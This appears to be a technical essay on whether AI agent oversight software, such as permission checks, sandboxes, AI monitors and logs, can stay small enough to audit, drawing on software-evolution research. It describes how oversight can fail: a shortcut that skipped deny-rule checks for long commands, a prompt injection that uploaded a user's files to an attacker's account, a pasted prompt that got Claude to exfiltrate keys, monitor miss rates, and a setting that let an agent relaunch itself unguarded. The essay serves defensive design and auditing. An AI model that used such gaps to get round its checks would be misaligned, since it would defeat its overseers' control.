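# Keeping AI oversight and control software small enough to audit

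## The software around an AI model and what auditing it means

A large language model produces text and cannot by itself open a file, run a program or send an email. AI agents that do these things consist of a model plus a lot of ordinary software, which controls which of the model's requests go through, passes those to the computer and returns the results. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on this software to limit what their agents can do and to detect when an agent has done something it shouldn't have.

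Nobody can predict what a model will do next by reading the billions of numbers inside it, but a programmer can read ordinary software, such as a permission check, and work out what it will do, as long as there isn't too much of it. Software in use tends to grow, though, and AI models now write much of the code at the companies concerned. If the controls become too large for people to check, relying on them comes to mean relying on the AI that wrote them.

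The software that turns a model into an agent is usually called the harness, though some papers use "scaffold" for much the same thing. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. It divides the harness into seven subsystems: the loop that calls the model, the connection to the model's provider, the tools, the memory, the safety and permission checks, the coordination of sub-agents, and the extension points where users add features. Only the safety and permission checks exist for safety, but the other six subsystems also matter for it.

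### One command, from request to record

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. To see the failure, the agent has to run the project's tests, which in many JavaScript projects means the shell command `npm test`. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this task through the source code of Anthropic's coding agent.

The model first writes a structured request that names a tool (the shell) and an input (the text of the command). Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness's main loop, a plain `while` loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats, parses the request and passes it on. Since the model has no other route to the machine, Liu and colleagues conclude that even a manipulated model cannot override the checks in the harness. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a command that passes the checks might edit the harness's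 own settings. This is presumably why OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps its configuration folder read-only even inside directories where the agent may write.

The harness next checks the request against a list of permission rules. In Claude Code, a rule that denies always overrides a rule that allows, even a more specific one, so a ban on all shell commands overrides an exception for `npm test`. Users can also attach hooks, which are their own small programs that run before a tool does and can refuse or rewrite the request. If no rule matches, the harness asks the user.

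In Claude Code, new sessions on most paid individual and team plans now send the agent's requests for approval to a monitor instead of to the human, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A monitor is software, often with a second AI model inside it, that examines an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this one works. The monitor's model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. The harness removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent can't persuade the monitor. It also removes the output of earlier tools, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no check, and only requests flagged by that check get a slower one with written reasoning. If the monitor refuses a request, the agent's model receives the reason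 and usually tries something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the human.

If the command passes, it may run inside a sandbox, software that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The sandbox matters because the text `npm test` reveals little about what the command will do, which is to run whatever script the project's files define under that name. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on every program the command starts, and network traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay that checks its destination. But the sandbox is optional in Claude Code. For each command, a function in the harness checks whether sandboxing is on, whether the call has opted out and whether the command is on a list of exclusions.

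The harness then returns the output to the model and appends the exchange to a transcript file. Companies can collect these records centrally. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When a security tool on an employee's computer raises an alert, an AI triage agent reads the matching logs and sends its analysis to the security staff. This agent is also a monitor, but it works after the event and can only help people notice problems.

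A monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run may still leave most of them unchecked. The reviewer in Codex, also an AI model, examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review, so the sandbox was the only barrier for them. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer approach in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

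### What has to work

Suppose someone has tampered with the test script so that it also tries to upload the programmer's private keys. The permission rules allow `npm test`, and the monitor probably does too, because the user asked for the tests to be run. The sandbox then has to stop the upload, and whether it does depends on the function that turned it on for this command, the settings that function reads, the underlying operating system, and the proxy.

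Detecting the upload depends on different code. The transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but a script can steal keys without printing them. The evidence would have to come from the proxy's log or from security software that monitors the whole machine. These controls can interfere with each other. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate customers couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, because the virtual machine that confined the agent also kept out their endpoint security software. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

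Permission checks, sandboxes, monitors and logs together make up the oversight software, the parts that people rely on to watch and limit an AI system. The trusted computing base is all the code that must work correctly for a stated protection to hold, whether or not that code is oversight software. The phrase comes from operating system security, where Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, applied it to all of a system's access control mechanisms. The protection "no command writes outside the project folder" depends on the operating system's kernel. The kernel is therefore part of the trusted computing base for that protection, though nobody would call it AI oversight software. A program for searching old logs is oversight software, but the protection doesn't depend on it.

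How much of a harness falls inside the trusted computing base depends on how its builders divided it up. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the entire agent, including its loop, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The user's credentials stayed outside, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms acted from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would have kept working even if the agent had taken complete control inside it. However long or buggy the harness inside the virtual machine was, the agent could touch only the folder the user picked, as long as the virtual machine software and the code that chose which folders to share worked correctly.

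Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It judges that the move weakens security only minimally, since the code that the agent runs is still confined. That seems right for that code, but the loop now runs directly on the user's computer, so any promise about what the loop does has to count the loop as trusted.

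At the other extreme, the trusted computing base includes nearly the whole harness. This happens most easily when the parts share a process, since code loaded into a running program can generally alter the data and functions that the rest of the program uses. Hermes, an open-source agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, reads the switch that disables approvals only once, at start-up, because a malicious add-on could otherwise flip it while the agent runs. Sharing a process can also weaken security without an attacker. In Claude Code, checking each part of a very long command against the deny rules froze the user interface. To keep the interface responsive, the harness skipped those checks for commands of more than fifty parts and showed one general approval prompt instead. Liu and colleagues, who cite outside security researchers for this case, take it as evidence that layers of protection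 can fail together.

Where credentials are kept also affects how much code has to be trusted. If the agent's commands can read the user's cloud keys, every check between the agent and the network has to work every time. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that asked Claude to send such keys to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, a monitor that judges actions by the user's intent would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic's deployment guidance suggests keeping credentials outside the boundary that contains the agent, which removes a great deal of code from the trusted computing base.

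The trusted computing base is still large, because kernels and virtual machine software are enormous, but many organisations have spent years attacking and repairing that software. In Anthropic's experience, the standard isolation layers held up, while a network proxy it had written itself failed. The code that most needs an audit is therefore the new code inside the trusted computing base, and that may be a fairly short list.

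### Audit, code review and testing

An audit is a systematic examination of a whole program against a stated requirement, by people who can reject the program. Code review means checking a single proposed change before a team merges it. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

IEEE (2008), an older engineering standard that has been inactive since 2019, also lists audits separately from inspections, walk-throughs, technical reviews and management reviews. NASA's software handbook requires auditors to base their conclusions only on collected evidence. Both treat auditing as a broad activity that can cover a project's plans and records, but for oversight software the main evidence is the program.

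The fifty-part shortcut in Claude Code shows why the difference between reviewing a change and auditing a program matters. A reviewer who looked only at that change would have seen a sensible fix for a frozen screen, and tests with commands of two or three parts would still have passed. An auditor who started from the requirement that the harness check every part of every command against the deny rules, and then traced each route by which a command can run, would have found the shortcut. An auditor can trace every route only if the program is short enough.

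An audit can also miss a flaw if it checks the code against the wrong requirement. The proxy that failed in Claude Cowork correctly limited traffic to approved destinations. One of those destinations was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. An auditor checking only that traffic went to approved destinations would have passed this code. Anthropic needed a requirement that covered whose account the traffic was for.

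### Measuring size, and what the measures miss

The simplest measure of a program's size is its number of lines, but counts differ in how they treat comments, blank lines, tests and generated files. Barbaste and colleagues count the lines in eleven harnesses, which range from a few thousand to over a million, and use the counts only to place each system by order of magnitude. A large total can also be misleading. In OpenCode, for example, one of the eleven, about three-fifths of the non-test code belongs to its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit.

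Churn is the number of lines added plus the number deleted over a period. A program that gains 5,000 lines and loses 5,000 in a month stays the same length, but its churn is 10,000, and an audit from the month before may be out of date. A program's dependencies are the outside packages it needs to run, plus the packages those need in turn. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function, it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

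Two short functions in the programming language Python show how length and complexity come apart:

```python
def record(action, log):
    entry = {"tool": action.tool}
    entry["path"] = action.path
    entry["user"] = action.user
    log.append(entry)

def permit(action, rules):
    if action.tool in rules.denied: return "deny"
    if action.path in rules.protected: return "ask"
    if action.user in rules.trusted: return "allow"
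    return "ask"
```

Each function has five lines. `record` always does the same thing, so its complexity is 1 and a single test exercises all of it. `permit` contains three decisions, so its complexity is 4, and a tester needs at least four cases to reach every outcome. Complexity can also understate the work of testing. For example, ten successive decisions with no early exit have a complexity of 11 but allow 1,024 routes through the code.

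If the line about trusted users is moved above the line about protected paths, a trusted user's agent can write to a protected file without asking anyone. The code's length is the same, its complexity is still 4, and the churn is two lines. An auditor also couldn't tell from these measures that `action.path` might be a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Anthropic warns that a harness has to resolve such links before it checks the path, or a link inside a permitted folder will lead out of it.

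The five lines of `permit` also don't show everything it allows, because the lists in `rules` are defined elsewhere. In real harnesses, too, much of the policy is defined outside the code that enforces it. OpenAI's Codex rules are a few lines each, and one in its published sample lets certain read-only GitHub commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI also documents a setting, `danger-full-access`, that removes all file and network limits without changing the length of the sandbox code. Users add their own exceptions too. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule to allow some shell commands, and Anthropic found that some of these rules allowed any command. Trębacz and colleagues found a Codex user whose settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with safeguards off. An audit of the program as shipped does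 not cover an installation with settings like these.

Prompts are another kind of policy that line counts tend to leave out. The monitor in Claude Code uses a fixed English template with slots for what to trust, what to block and what to exempt, and the default text has more than twenty blocking rules. Codex's equivalent is in two text files in its public code repository, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Anyone can read these files, which is an advantage. But changing one sentence can change what the monitor blocks, and the independent paths through English text can't be counted as they can in code.

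A program's line count can also leave out the libraries it depends on. Mini-SWE-agent, a research agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines partly because it uses an outside package, LiteLLM, to communicate with models. Sandboxes show how arbitrary these counts can be. On Linux, Anthropic's instructions have users separately install a tool called bubblewrap to enforce the limits on files, while OpenAI copies bubblewrap's source code into Codex and compiles it there. Bubblewrap therefore adds lines only to Codex, even though both products rely on it.

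The last omission is the hardest to repair, because a monitor with an AI model inside depends on that model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and nobody can audit those by reading them as code. Anthropic had to measure its monitor by experiment. The monitor let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Reading the harness, the code around the model, could not have produced those figures, and a new model behind the same code would need new ones. People can still read that code to check what text the model receives, what the harness does with the verdict, and what happens if none arrives. In Codex, for example, a reviewer that times out or returns garbled output counts as a refusal.

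Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether anyone can make oversight software with so little new code in its trusted computing base that a few people could read all of it. The second is whether the software can stay that small while its owners keep changing it to suit new models, tools and attacks.

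## Theories of why software grows and why security software should be small

Meir Lehman gave the best-known account of why programs keep growing once people use them. In 1969, while working at IBM, he wrote an internal study of how the company could program more effectively. It had no effect on IBM's practices but started a field of research, as Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues recount in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013). Lehman and his colleague Belady later tracked IBM's OS/360 operating system through about 26 releases. For most of that history, its number of modules rose along a smooth curve that nobody at IBM had planned.

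### Three kinds of program

Lehman first claimed these patterns only for large programs. He came to call a program "large" if at least two groups of people had built or maintained it, whatever its length. Programs of similar size still behaved differently, so in 1980 he dropped size and classified programs by how they relate to the world.

An S-type program only has to satisfy a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A function that sorts a list, for example, is correct if its output contains the same items in the right order and wrong otherwise, regardless of changes in the world.

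A P-type program works on a problem that people can state but a computer can solve only approximately, such as choosing a good move in chess. Lehman later decided that he could treat most P-type programs as one of the other two types and largely stopped using the category.

An E-type program carries out some human or social activity, and its owners judge it by results. It also changes that activity. When a company installs software to approve expenses, employees learn what gets through, managers ask for new rules, and programmers revise the software. Lehman concluded from this that nobody can ever rely on an E-type program to be correct, which he called the principle of uncertainty. An audit can still find faults, but its conclusions apply to one version in one set of circumstances.

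This classification doesn't depend on a program's length. A 300-line monitor can be E-type. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) classes compilers as S-type because most of them now have formal specifications. Keeping a program short therefore doesn't exempt it from the pressures Lehman described.

### The laws, and the condition in one of them

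Lehman eventually proposed eight laws for E-type programs. Four of them matter most for audit, given here in the wording of Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*:

| Law | What it asserts about E-type programs |
|---|---|
| Continuing change | They "must be continually adapted else they become progressively less satisfactory" |
| Increasing complexity | As a program evolves, "its complexity increases unless work is done to maintain or reduce it" |
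| Continuing growth | Their functional content "must be continually increased to maintain user satisfaction over their lifetime" |
| Declining quality | Their quality "will appear to be declining unless they are rigorously maintained and adapted" |

Under Lehman's complexity law, a system becomes more complex as people change it unless someone works to prevent this. Lehman included that condition in the law's first version, in 1974, and kept it through every rewording, but people often forget it. Belady and Lehman themselves omitted it in 1976, when they wrote in *A model of large program development* that a system's structure "inevitably degenerates" as people change it. An owner who pays for the work can keep complexity level. Herraiz and colleagues report that later studies of open-source programs confirmed continuing change and growth but mostly failed to find the rise in complexity.

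The growth law has no such condition, but it concerns what a program can do rather than how many lines it has. A program can gain abilities with few new lines, for instance through an outside library or a longer list of settings, and the auditor still has to check the new behaviour.

Lehman and Ramil explain why a program's complexity rises unless someone works to limit it. Programmers add each change on top of earlier ones, and the changes fit the original design less and less well as the program ages. The people who understood that design may have left. The number of possible interactions between parts also grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Ten modules can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the places where one might disrupt another. A module that runs in its own process and accepts only one kind of message rules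 out most of these interactions, which is a large part of the case for isolating a permission check from the rest of a harness.

Work such as deleting dead code, restructuring, and updating documentation keeps complexity down. Lehman and Ramil call this work "anti-regressive" and admit that it poses a paradox. It slows the program's improvement now by taking programmers away from new features, and users see almost nothing for it, but if the owners skip it, every later change takes more work. Lehman expected managers to prefer the visible short-term benefit unless pressure came from the top of the organisation (quoted in Adrian Colyer's 2020 summary of the 1980 paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*). For oversight software, an audit that can reject the program could supply some of that pressure.

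Another of the eight laws, the conservation of familiarity, describes a limit on growth. A program evolves well only if its developers and users keep their mastery of it, and a release that adds too much weakens that mastery. Lehman and Ramil turned this into a planning rule, with a threshold equal to the average growth over the last five or so releases plus twice the standard deviation. A release that would grow the program by about that much or more is very risky and will probably need a clean-up release after it. For a program that has gained an average of ten modules per release, with a standard deviation of three, the threshold is sixteen modules.

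This constraint on growth depends on people having to understand a program before they extend it. If an AI model writes the extension, a team can add far more code than it understands, and the program may still work well enough that nobody notices the gap in understanding. Lehman's data come from programs that people wrote by hand, so they can't settle whether the constraint still holds.

### Technical debt

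Technical debt is the extra work that a design or coding shortcut causes later. Cunningham (1992) introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on investment software. Cunningham compared shipping a first attempt to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. The interest is the time they lose to not-quite-right code until they do.

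Cunningham's product had about four megabytes of source code, and each member of the small team kept at least a general knowledge of all of it. He warned that too much immature code would make the program "unmasterable" even if it worked and the customers were happy. Programmers would then specialise in their own parts of the code, and the product would become inflexible. His worry was close to an auditor's, because nobody could then say how the whole program behaves.

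Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, extended the idea to systems built around trained models. Writing from experience at Google, they argued that much of the debt in such systems lies between the parts, where cleaning up any single file won't remove it. Their examples of how it builds up carry over easily to harnesses:

- Programmers write "glue code" to get data into and out of a general-purpose package. In a mature system, the learning code might be 5% of the total at most and the glue at least 95%.
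- The lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of code, and teams often don't test them.
- Engineers try out ideas as extra branches in the live program and leave the branches there afterwards. Each one is cheap, but testing all their combinations becomes difficult or impossible.

The last of these can be very expensive. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again. The often-repeated 95% figure is their suggestion of what a mature system might look like, not a measurement.

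Two groups of researchers have since defined "agentic technical debt". *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) defines it as the liability that builds up when teams patch together prompts, memory, tool definitions, control policies and monitoring faster than they can validate and govern them. The paper distinguishes this debt from the "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an agent's unpredictable behaviour within acceptable bounds. The tax includes monitoring, retries, human escalation, and retesting after a change of model. A team can eliminate the debt, but some of the tax remains for as long as it runs the agent.

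A companion paper, *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026), turns the definitions into equations. Each component of debt, such as the debt in the prompts or the tool definitions, gets a score between 0 and 1, which changes from one period to the next like this:

```
next debt = (1 − φR) × debt + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE
```

R is the effort spent on clean-up. X is the pressure for changes, Q is the share of changes that the team makes as shortcuts, and G is the strength of its tests and other governance. V is how much the underlying platform changes, and E is how exposed the system is to those changes. The Greek letters are conversion factors.

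A team that takes no shortcuts (Q = 0) still acquires debt when its supplier changes the model, because the last term remains. With steady clean-up, debt eventually stops rising, which matches Lehman's law that complexity grows unless developers work to reduce it. If a team removes a fifth of its debt each month and takes on 0.04 of new debt, the score settles at 0.2, where the two amounts are equal. If the team removes only a tenth each month, the score settles at 0.4.

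Very little of this is based on data. The companion paper simulates an agent that pays invoices. At 10,000 transactions a month, the agent's stochastic tax rises from $0.69 to $1.34 per transaction as the debt score goes from 0 to 1. The authors chose the parameters and call them illustrative. The model also multiplies every cost by a factor that rises with debt, so the simulation was almost certain to show this increase. The only real system in the governance paper is an insurance workflow that one of the authors observed, in which agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another and a change to one step could mean revalidating the whole chain. The paper gives no measurements of this workflow.

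In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) take 31 kinds of debt that their earlier literature review found in AI systems and work out what each would look like in agents. The mapping reinterprets that review, so it is better read as a list of things to look for than as the empirical contribution they call it. The 2026 papers give plausible reasons why harnesses would become harder to audit, but they don't estimate how quickly this would happen.

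### The reference monitor

Security engineers had meanwhile concluded that some programs must be small, whatever the pressures to grow. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. Expert testers could attack a system and report the holes they found, but they couldn't tell how many were left.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force, proposed building the protection around a reference monitor, a mechanism that allows or denies attempts by users and running programs to access files and other resources. (It differs from the AI monitors described earlier, which assess whether an action looks harmful.) Every access attempt must go through the reference monitor, which must be impossible to tamper with and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

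The first two requirements depend on the third, because people can trace every route to the check and find everything that can write to the check's memory and settings only if the program is small. Claude Code's fifty-part shortcut broke the first requirement, and the program was too large for this to be obvious.

The requirement does not specify a maximum number of lines. "Small enough" depends on who analyzes the code and with what tools, so a better method of analysis would raise the limit.

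The reference monitor design also allows for change. The mechanism looks up who may do what in a separate database, so administrators can add users and files without touching the code. Lehman had a similar idea in the 1980 paper. According to Colyer's summary, he claimed that designers can always keep dividing an E-type system until each module is small and definite enough to write as an S-type program. If he was right, a harness could change constantly around a checker that stays the same. The permissions would still need checking, because a careless entry can make the system insecure even when the mechanism works perfectly.

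### The argument that oversight software must outgrow audit

Put together, Lehman's laws and Anderson's requirement suggest a pessimistic argument:

1. Oversight software is E-type.
2. E-type programs grow.
3. The effort of auditing a program rises with its size.
4. The capacity to audit does not keep up.

If all four premises are true, oversight software will eventually be too large to audit, however small it starts, provided that the growth also happens in code the audit must cover. A harness can double in length because its owner adds a better terminal display. If that display runs where it can't affect the permission checks, the auditors of those checks have no more code to read than before. Lehman's laws describe whole systems and don't specify which parts grow.

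Continuing change also strengthens the argument, because it can make an audit obsolete even when the program stays the same length. Suppose a team can audit 5,000 lines a month, so that a 20,000-line monitor takes four months. If programmers add 1,000 lines and delete 1,000 every month, they will have added or deleted 8,000 lines by the time the audit ends, and the auditors will have approved a version that nobody runs any more. They could audit only the changes from then on, but a change to one part can invalidate what they concluded about another. A program therefore has to be stable as well as small, at least in the parts that people rely on.

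Researchers can measure how fast these programs grow, how effort rises with size, and how much people and their tools can check. Whether oversight software is E-type depends partly on how the term is defined, and the answer differs between parts of the software.

#### A network filter with a fixed rule

A filter that allows connections only to destinations on an approved list looks like an S-type program. Its specification fits in a sentence, and a programmer could write it formally. When the company gives its agents a new tool or swaps in a new model, the filter's code doesn't change, because nothing in it depends on which tools or models are in use. At most, somebody adds an address to the list. The argument therefore seems to fail at its first premise.

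Lehman and Ramil would object that an S-type component acquires E-type characteristics once it operates in the real world. A compiler has a formal specification, but developers must revise it when the programming language changes. The proxy in Claude Cowork likewise enforced its rule correctly, but the rule needed revising. The rule fit in one sentence, but a filter that also checks whose account the traffic belongs to has to read credentials inside the messages, and must be updated whenever the format of those messages changes.

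This objection means that the rule may need revising, but the filter need not grow. Its owners can close the gap outside the filter, for instance by removing the approved destination that attackers can exploit, if the product can do without it. They can also replace one short rule with another. Each revision begins with a new specification, and auditors can check the new program against it from scratch. Such a filter is therefore E-type only in a weak sense, and owners willing to refuse features have a good chance of keeping it small.

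#### A monitor that must interpret every new tool

A monitor that has to decide whether an agent's action is harmful or goes beyond what the user asked for is an E-type program in Lehman's classification. Nobody can write a complete specification of "harmful", and people will judge the monitor by its results. Each new tool also adds consequences that the monitor has to interpret. If the agent can now share a calendar, the monitor has to account for the fact that sharing can disclose information, that the recipient's address matters more than the event's title, and that withdrawing the invitation later doesn't undo the disclosure. Attackers also study what the monitor blocks and adapt to it.

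Designers might try to split such a monitor as Lehman suggested. Small adapters would translate each tool's requests into a short fixed vocabulary (read, write, send, delete, pay), and a checker that never changes would apply rules to the result. This would help auditors, who could review the adapters one at a time. But if an adapter translates a payment as a read, the checker will allow it. Every adapter is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which would still grow with the number of tools.

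Putting an AI model inside the monitor changes where the growth happens. The model may already be able to recognise what sharing a calendar does, so the programmers may need no new code, or only another sentence in the prompt. The line count then stays flat while the monitor has to judge a wider range of behaviour. People have to repeat their experiments on the monitor whenever the tools or the model change, so the owner has avoided some of what Hydari and colleagues call debt but accepted more of what they call tax.

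A sandbox is closer to the filter. Whatever tools an agent has on a machine, they act there by opening files, starting programs and making connections, which the operating system already controls with a fairly stable set of operations. But a sandbox can't distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one if both go to the same mail server. The more a control depends on what an action means, the more firmly E-type it is. The premise is true of monitors that assess intent and much weaker for controls that only restrict access, and a company needs both.

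### What adds code and what might remove it

New tools are the most obvious source of growth. Hydari and colleagues describe teams that patch prompts and add wrappers around tools before deciding how the parts should connect, and each new connection is one more thing that can break and has to be monitored. New models also add work, because a prompt or tool request that was reliable with the old model may behave differently with the new one, and the quickest fix is often to add another special case.

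Software also grows after incidents, because a failure makes it easy to justify adding a check, and the people who add it seldom have a reason to remove an old one. Hydari and colleagues describe the same pattern in prompts, where teams keep adding instructions ("do not promise refunds") until nobody can safely edit the text. They recommend moving some of these constraints into ordinary deterministic checks, which is probably better for an auditor even though it makes the code longer. Much of their other advice (a gateway for models, a registry of prompts and tools, a policy service, fuller logging) also adds software, some of it for oversight.

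Better models may counter this growth by making some harness code unnecessary. This is most likely for code that makes up for a model's weaknesses, such as code that repairs badly formed requests or breaks a task into steps that the model could now plan itself. Better models may not reduce the code that exists because people can't fully trust them. A model that makes fewer mistakes might need fewer checks against accidents, but a more capable model can also find more ways around a restriction, so its owner may want more checks against deliberate misbehaviour. Even when code becomes redundant, somebody has to notice and delete it, which is the kind of anti-regressive work that Lehman expected managers to put off.

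## What the histories of long-lived programs show about growth

The argument that oversight software must eventually become too large to audit depends on the premise that programs in use grow. Researchers have tested this premise on dozens of older programs, mostly by measuring successive releases.

Belady and Lehman's records of OS/360 gave each release's date, its size in modules, the number of modules that programmers had added, deleted or changed, and the labour, machine time and cost. Herraiz and colleagues note that Belady and Lehman had no direct access to the source code, so they couldn't measure its complexity. Instead, they used the share of modules that programmers worked on in each release. If a typical change affects more modules than it used to, the modules have presumably become more dependent on one another.

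*Lehman and Belady*, a short web summary, reports that the total number of modules grew linearly with the release number, while the number affected by each release grew exponentially. The exponential growth can't go on for long, since a release can't change more modules than exist. Programmers also spent more and more of their time repairing flaws that earlier repairs had introduced. For an auditor, the growth in affected modules is worse than the growth in total modules, because each release invalidates more of the previous audit.

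### Whether growth slows down

Lehman expected a program's growth to slow as its complexity increased. His collaborator Turski proposed a formula in which the number of modules added in each release equals a constant amount of effort divided by the square of the program's current size. A program that gains 80 modules per release when it has 1,000 would gain only 20 when it has 2,000. If the formula were right, auditors could expect large programs to grow very slowly.

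The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, did the opposite. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 versions from March 1994 to January 2000. The first had about 165,000 lines, including comments and blank lines, and by 2000 the kernel had 2.2 million. Without comments and blanks, the size of the development versions followed this curve almost exactly:

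```
lines of code = 0.21 × days² + 252 × days + 90,055
```

The slope of the curve is 0.42 × days + 252, where "days" is the number of days since version 1.0. The kernel was therefore gaining about 250 lines a day at the start and nearly 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected that these studies counted lines, while he had counted modules. Herraiz and colleagues are unconvinced because several later studies, some covering thousands of programs, found the two measures comparable.

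Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, followed the kernel through 810 releases, up to August 2008. Its growth accelerated until about 2003 and then became closer to linear. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had predicted in 1999 that growth would slow because the functions people needed from the kernel would stabilise. The number of system calls, the requests programs can make of the kernel, did start to level off around 2003. But the kernel as a whole kept growing, and the number of configuration options grew faster and faster. This makes an auditor's job harder, because each new on-off option can double the number of kernels someone might build.

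On average, about 60% of the kernel's lines were in the two directories that hold code for particular processors and devices. Any one machine uses only a small portion of this code, so an auditor of one company's servers could skip most of it. But the two directories' share of the kernel stayed roughly constant, so the rest of the kernel must have grown about as fast.

Few programs have accelerated as Linux did. In a sample that included Linux and several related kernels, Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) found faster-than-linear growth only exceptionally, while many systems grew linearly. (The survey by Herraiz and colleagues misleadingly cites this study as confirming the Linux result.) The survey also describes a study by Koch of 8,621 projects on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software. About 40% accelerated, and these were usually large projects with many contributors. Most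 of the others had a single developer or had stopped, and a stopped project looks as if its growth had slowed naturally. Neither study gives much reason to expect complexity to stop a busy project from growing.

The best evidence for the slowdown in growth that Lehman predicted comes from commercial software. In 1988 Pirzada compared three branches of Unix, and according to the survey, growth slowed only in the commercial branch. It accelerated in Berkeley's academic branch. Pirzada thought that commercial pressure both constrained growth and damaged the structure of the code. AI companies' harnesses are also commercial products, so they may grow more like the commercial branch, but a slowdown caused by deteriorating code would do little to help an auditor.

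Nearly every program in these studies grew, though at different speeds. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) analysed 705 releases of nine open-source programs with a combined history of 108 years. All nine grew in lines, modules and definitions. The file-sharing server Samba went from 5,514 lines to more than a million in 15 years, while the routing program Quagga grew by only 14% in five years.

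Two of the nine programs are closer to oversight software, because people rely on them for security. The OpenSSH server, which controls remote logins to a computer, grew from 12,819 lines to 52,284 in a little over nine years. The file server vsftpd ("Very Secure FTP Daemon") grew from 6,774 lines to 15,711 in eight years. These counts leave out test programs and client software, so they are fairly close to the amount of code an auditor of the server would have to read.

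*Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou, 2015) tested Lehman's laws on 686 versions of 30 web applications, dating from 2003 to 2014. It confirmed continuing change and continuing growth, as did every open-source study in the survey. Most of those studies contradict the law of conservation of familiarity, so the limit it places on growth was already unreliable when people wrote all the code.

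### Two programs that stopped or shrank

The clearest exception is glibc, the library of standard functions that most Linux systems use. Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, reconstructed its history month by month from 1991 to 2011 (FLOSS means free and open-source software). The library grew by about 1,400 lines a month until 1994 and by about 7,500 a month from 1995 to 2005. For the next six years its size stayed between 1.06 and 1.11 million lines, while programmers went on fixing bugs and adapting it to new machines, and almost all Linux systems still used it. A program can therefore keep changing and stay useful for years without getting bigger.

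Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues suggest that glibc had entered a servicing stage, in which programmers make repairs but add few functions, and that it would eventually satisfy fewer users. I think specification matters more than age here.

Published standards, which change slowly, define much of what glibc must do, so its programmers had fewer new demands to meet than programmers working on a web application. Parts of oversight software with a stable specification, such as a network filter, should benefit in the same way. But glibc levelled off at a million lines, when it was already far too large to audit.

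Owners can also shrink a program. *Towards a Better Understanding of Software Evolution*, an earlier paper by the same team (Xie, Chen and Neamtiu), covers seven of the nine programs and 653 releases. It reports only one major drop in size. The developers of BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, completely rewrote two components and cut the server from 254,000 lines to 206,000. By 2009 the server had about 322,000 lines, so the rewrite had only delayed its growth.

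### Why the studies disagree about complexity

The studies agree on growth much more than on Lehman's complexity law. Their results depend heavily on how they measured complexity:

| Study | Measure of complexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli and Feitelson | Total cyclomatic complexity | Rose |
| | Average per function | Fell |
| Neamtiu and colleagues | Total cyclomatic complexity | Rose in all 9 programs |
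| | Cyclomatic complexity divided by possible pairs of modules | Rose in 3 of 9 |
| | Average number of calls per function | Rose in 2 of 9 |
| Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou | Cyclomatic complexity per line | Rose in 6 of 30 programs, fell in 12, no clear trend in 12 |
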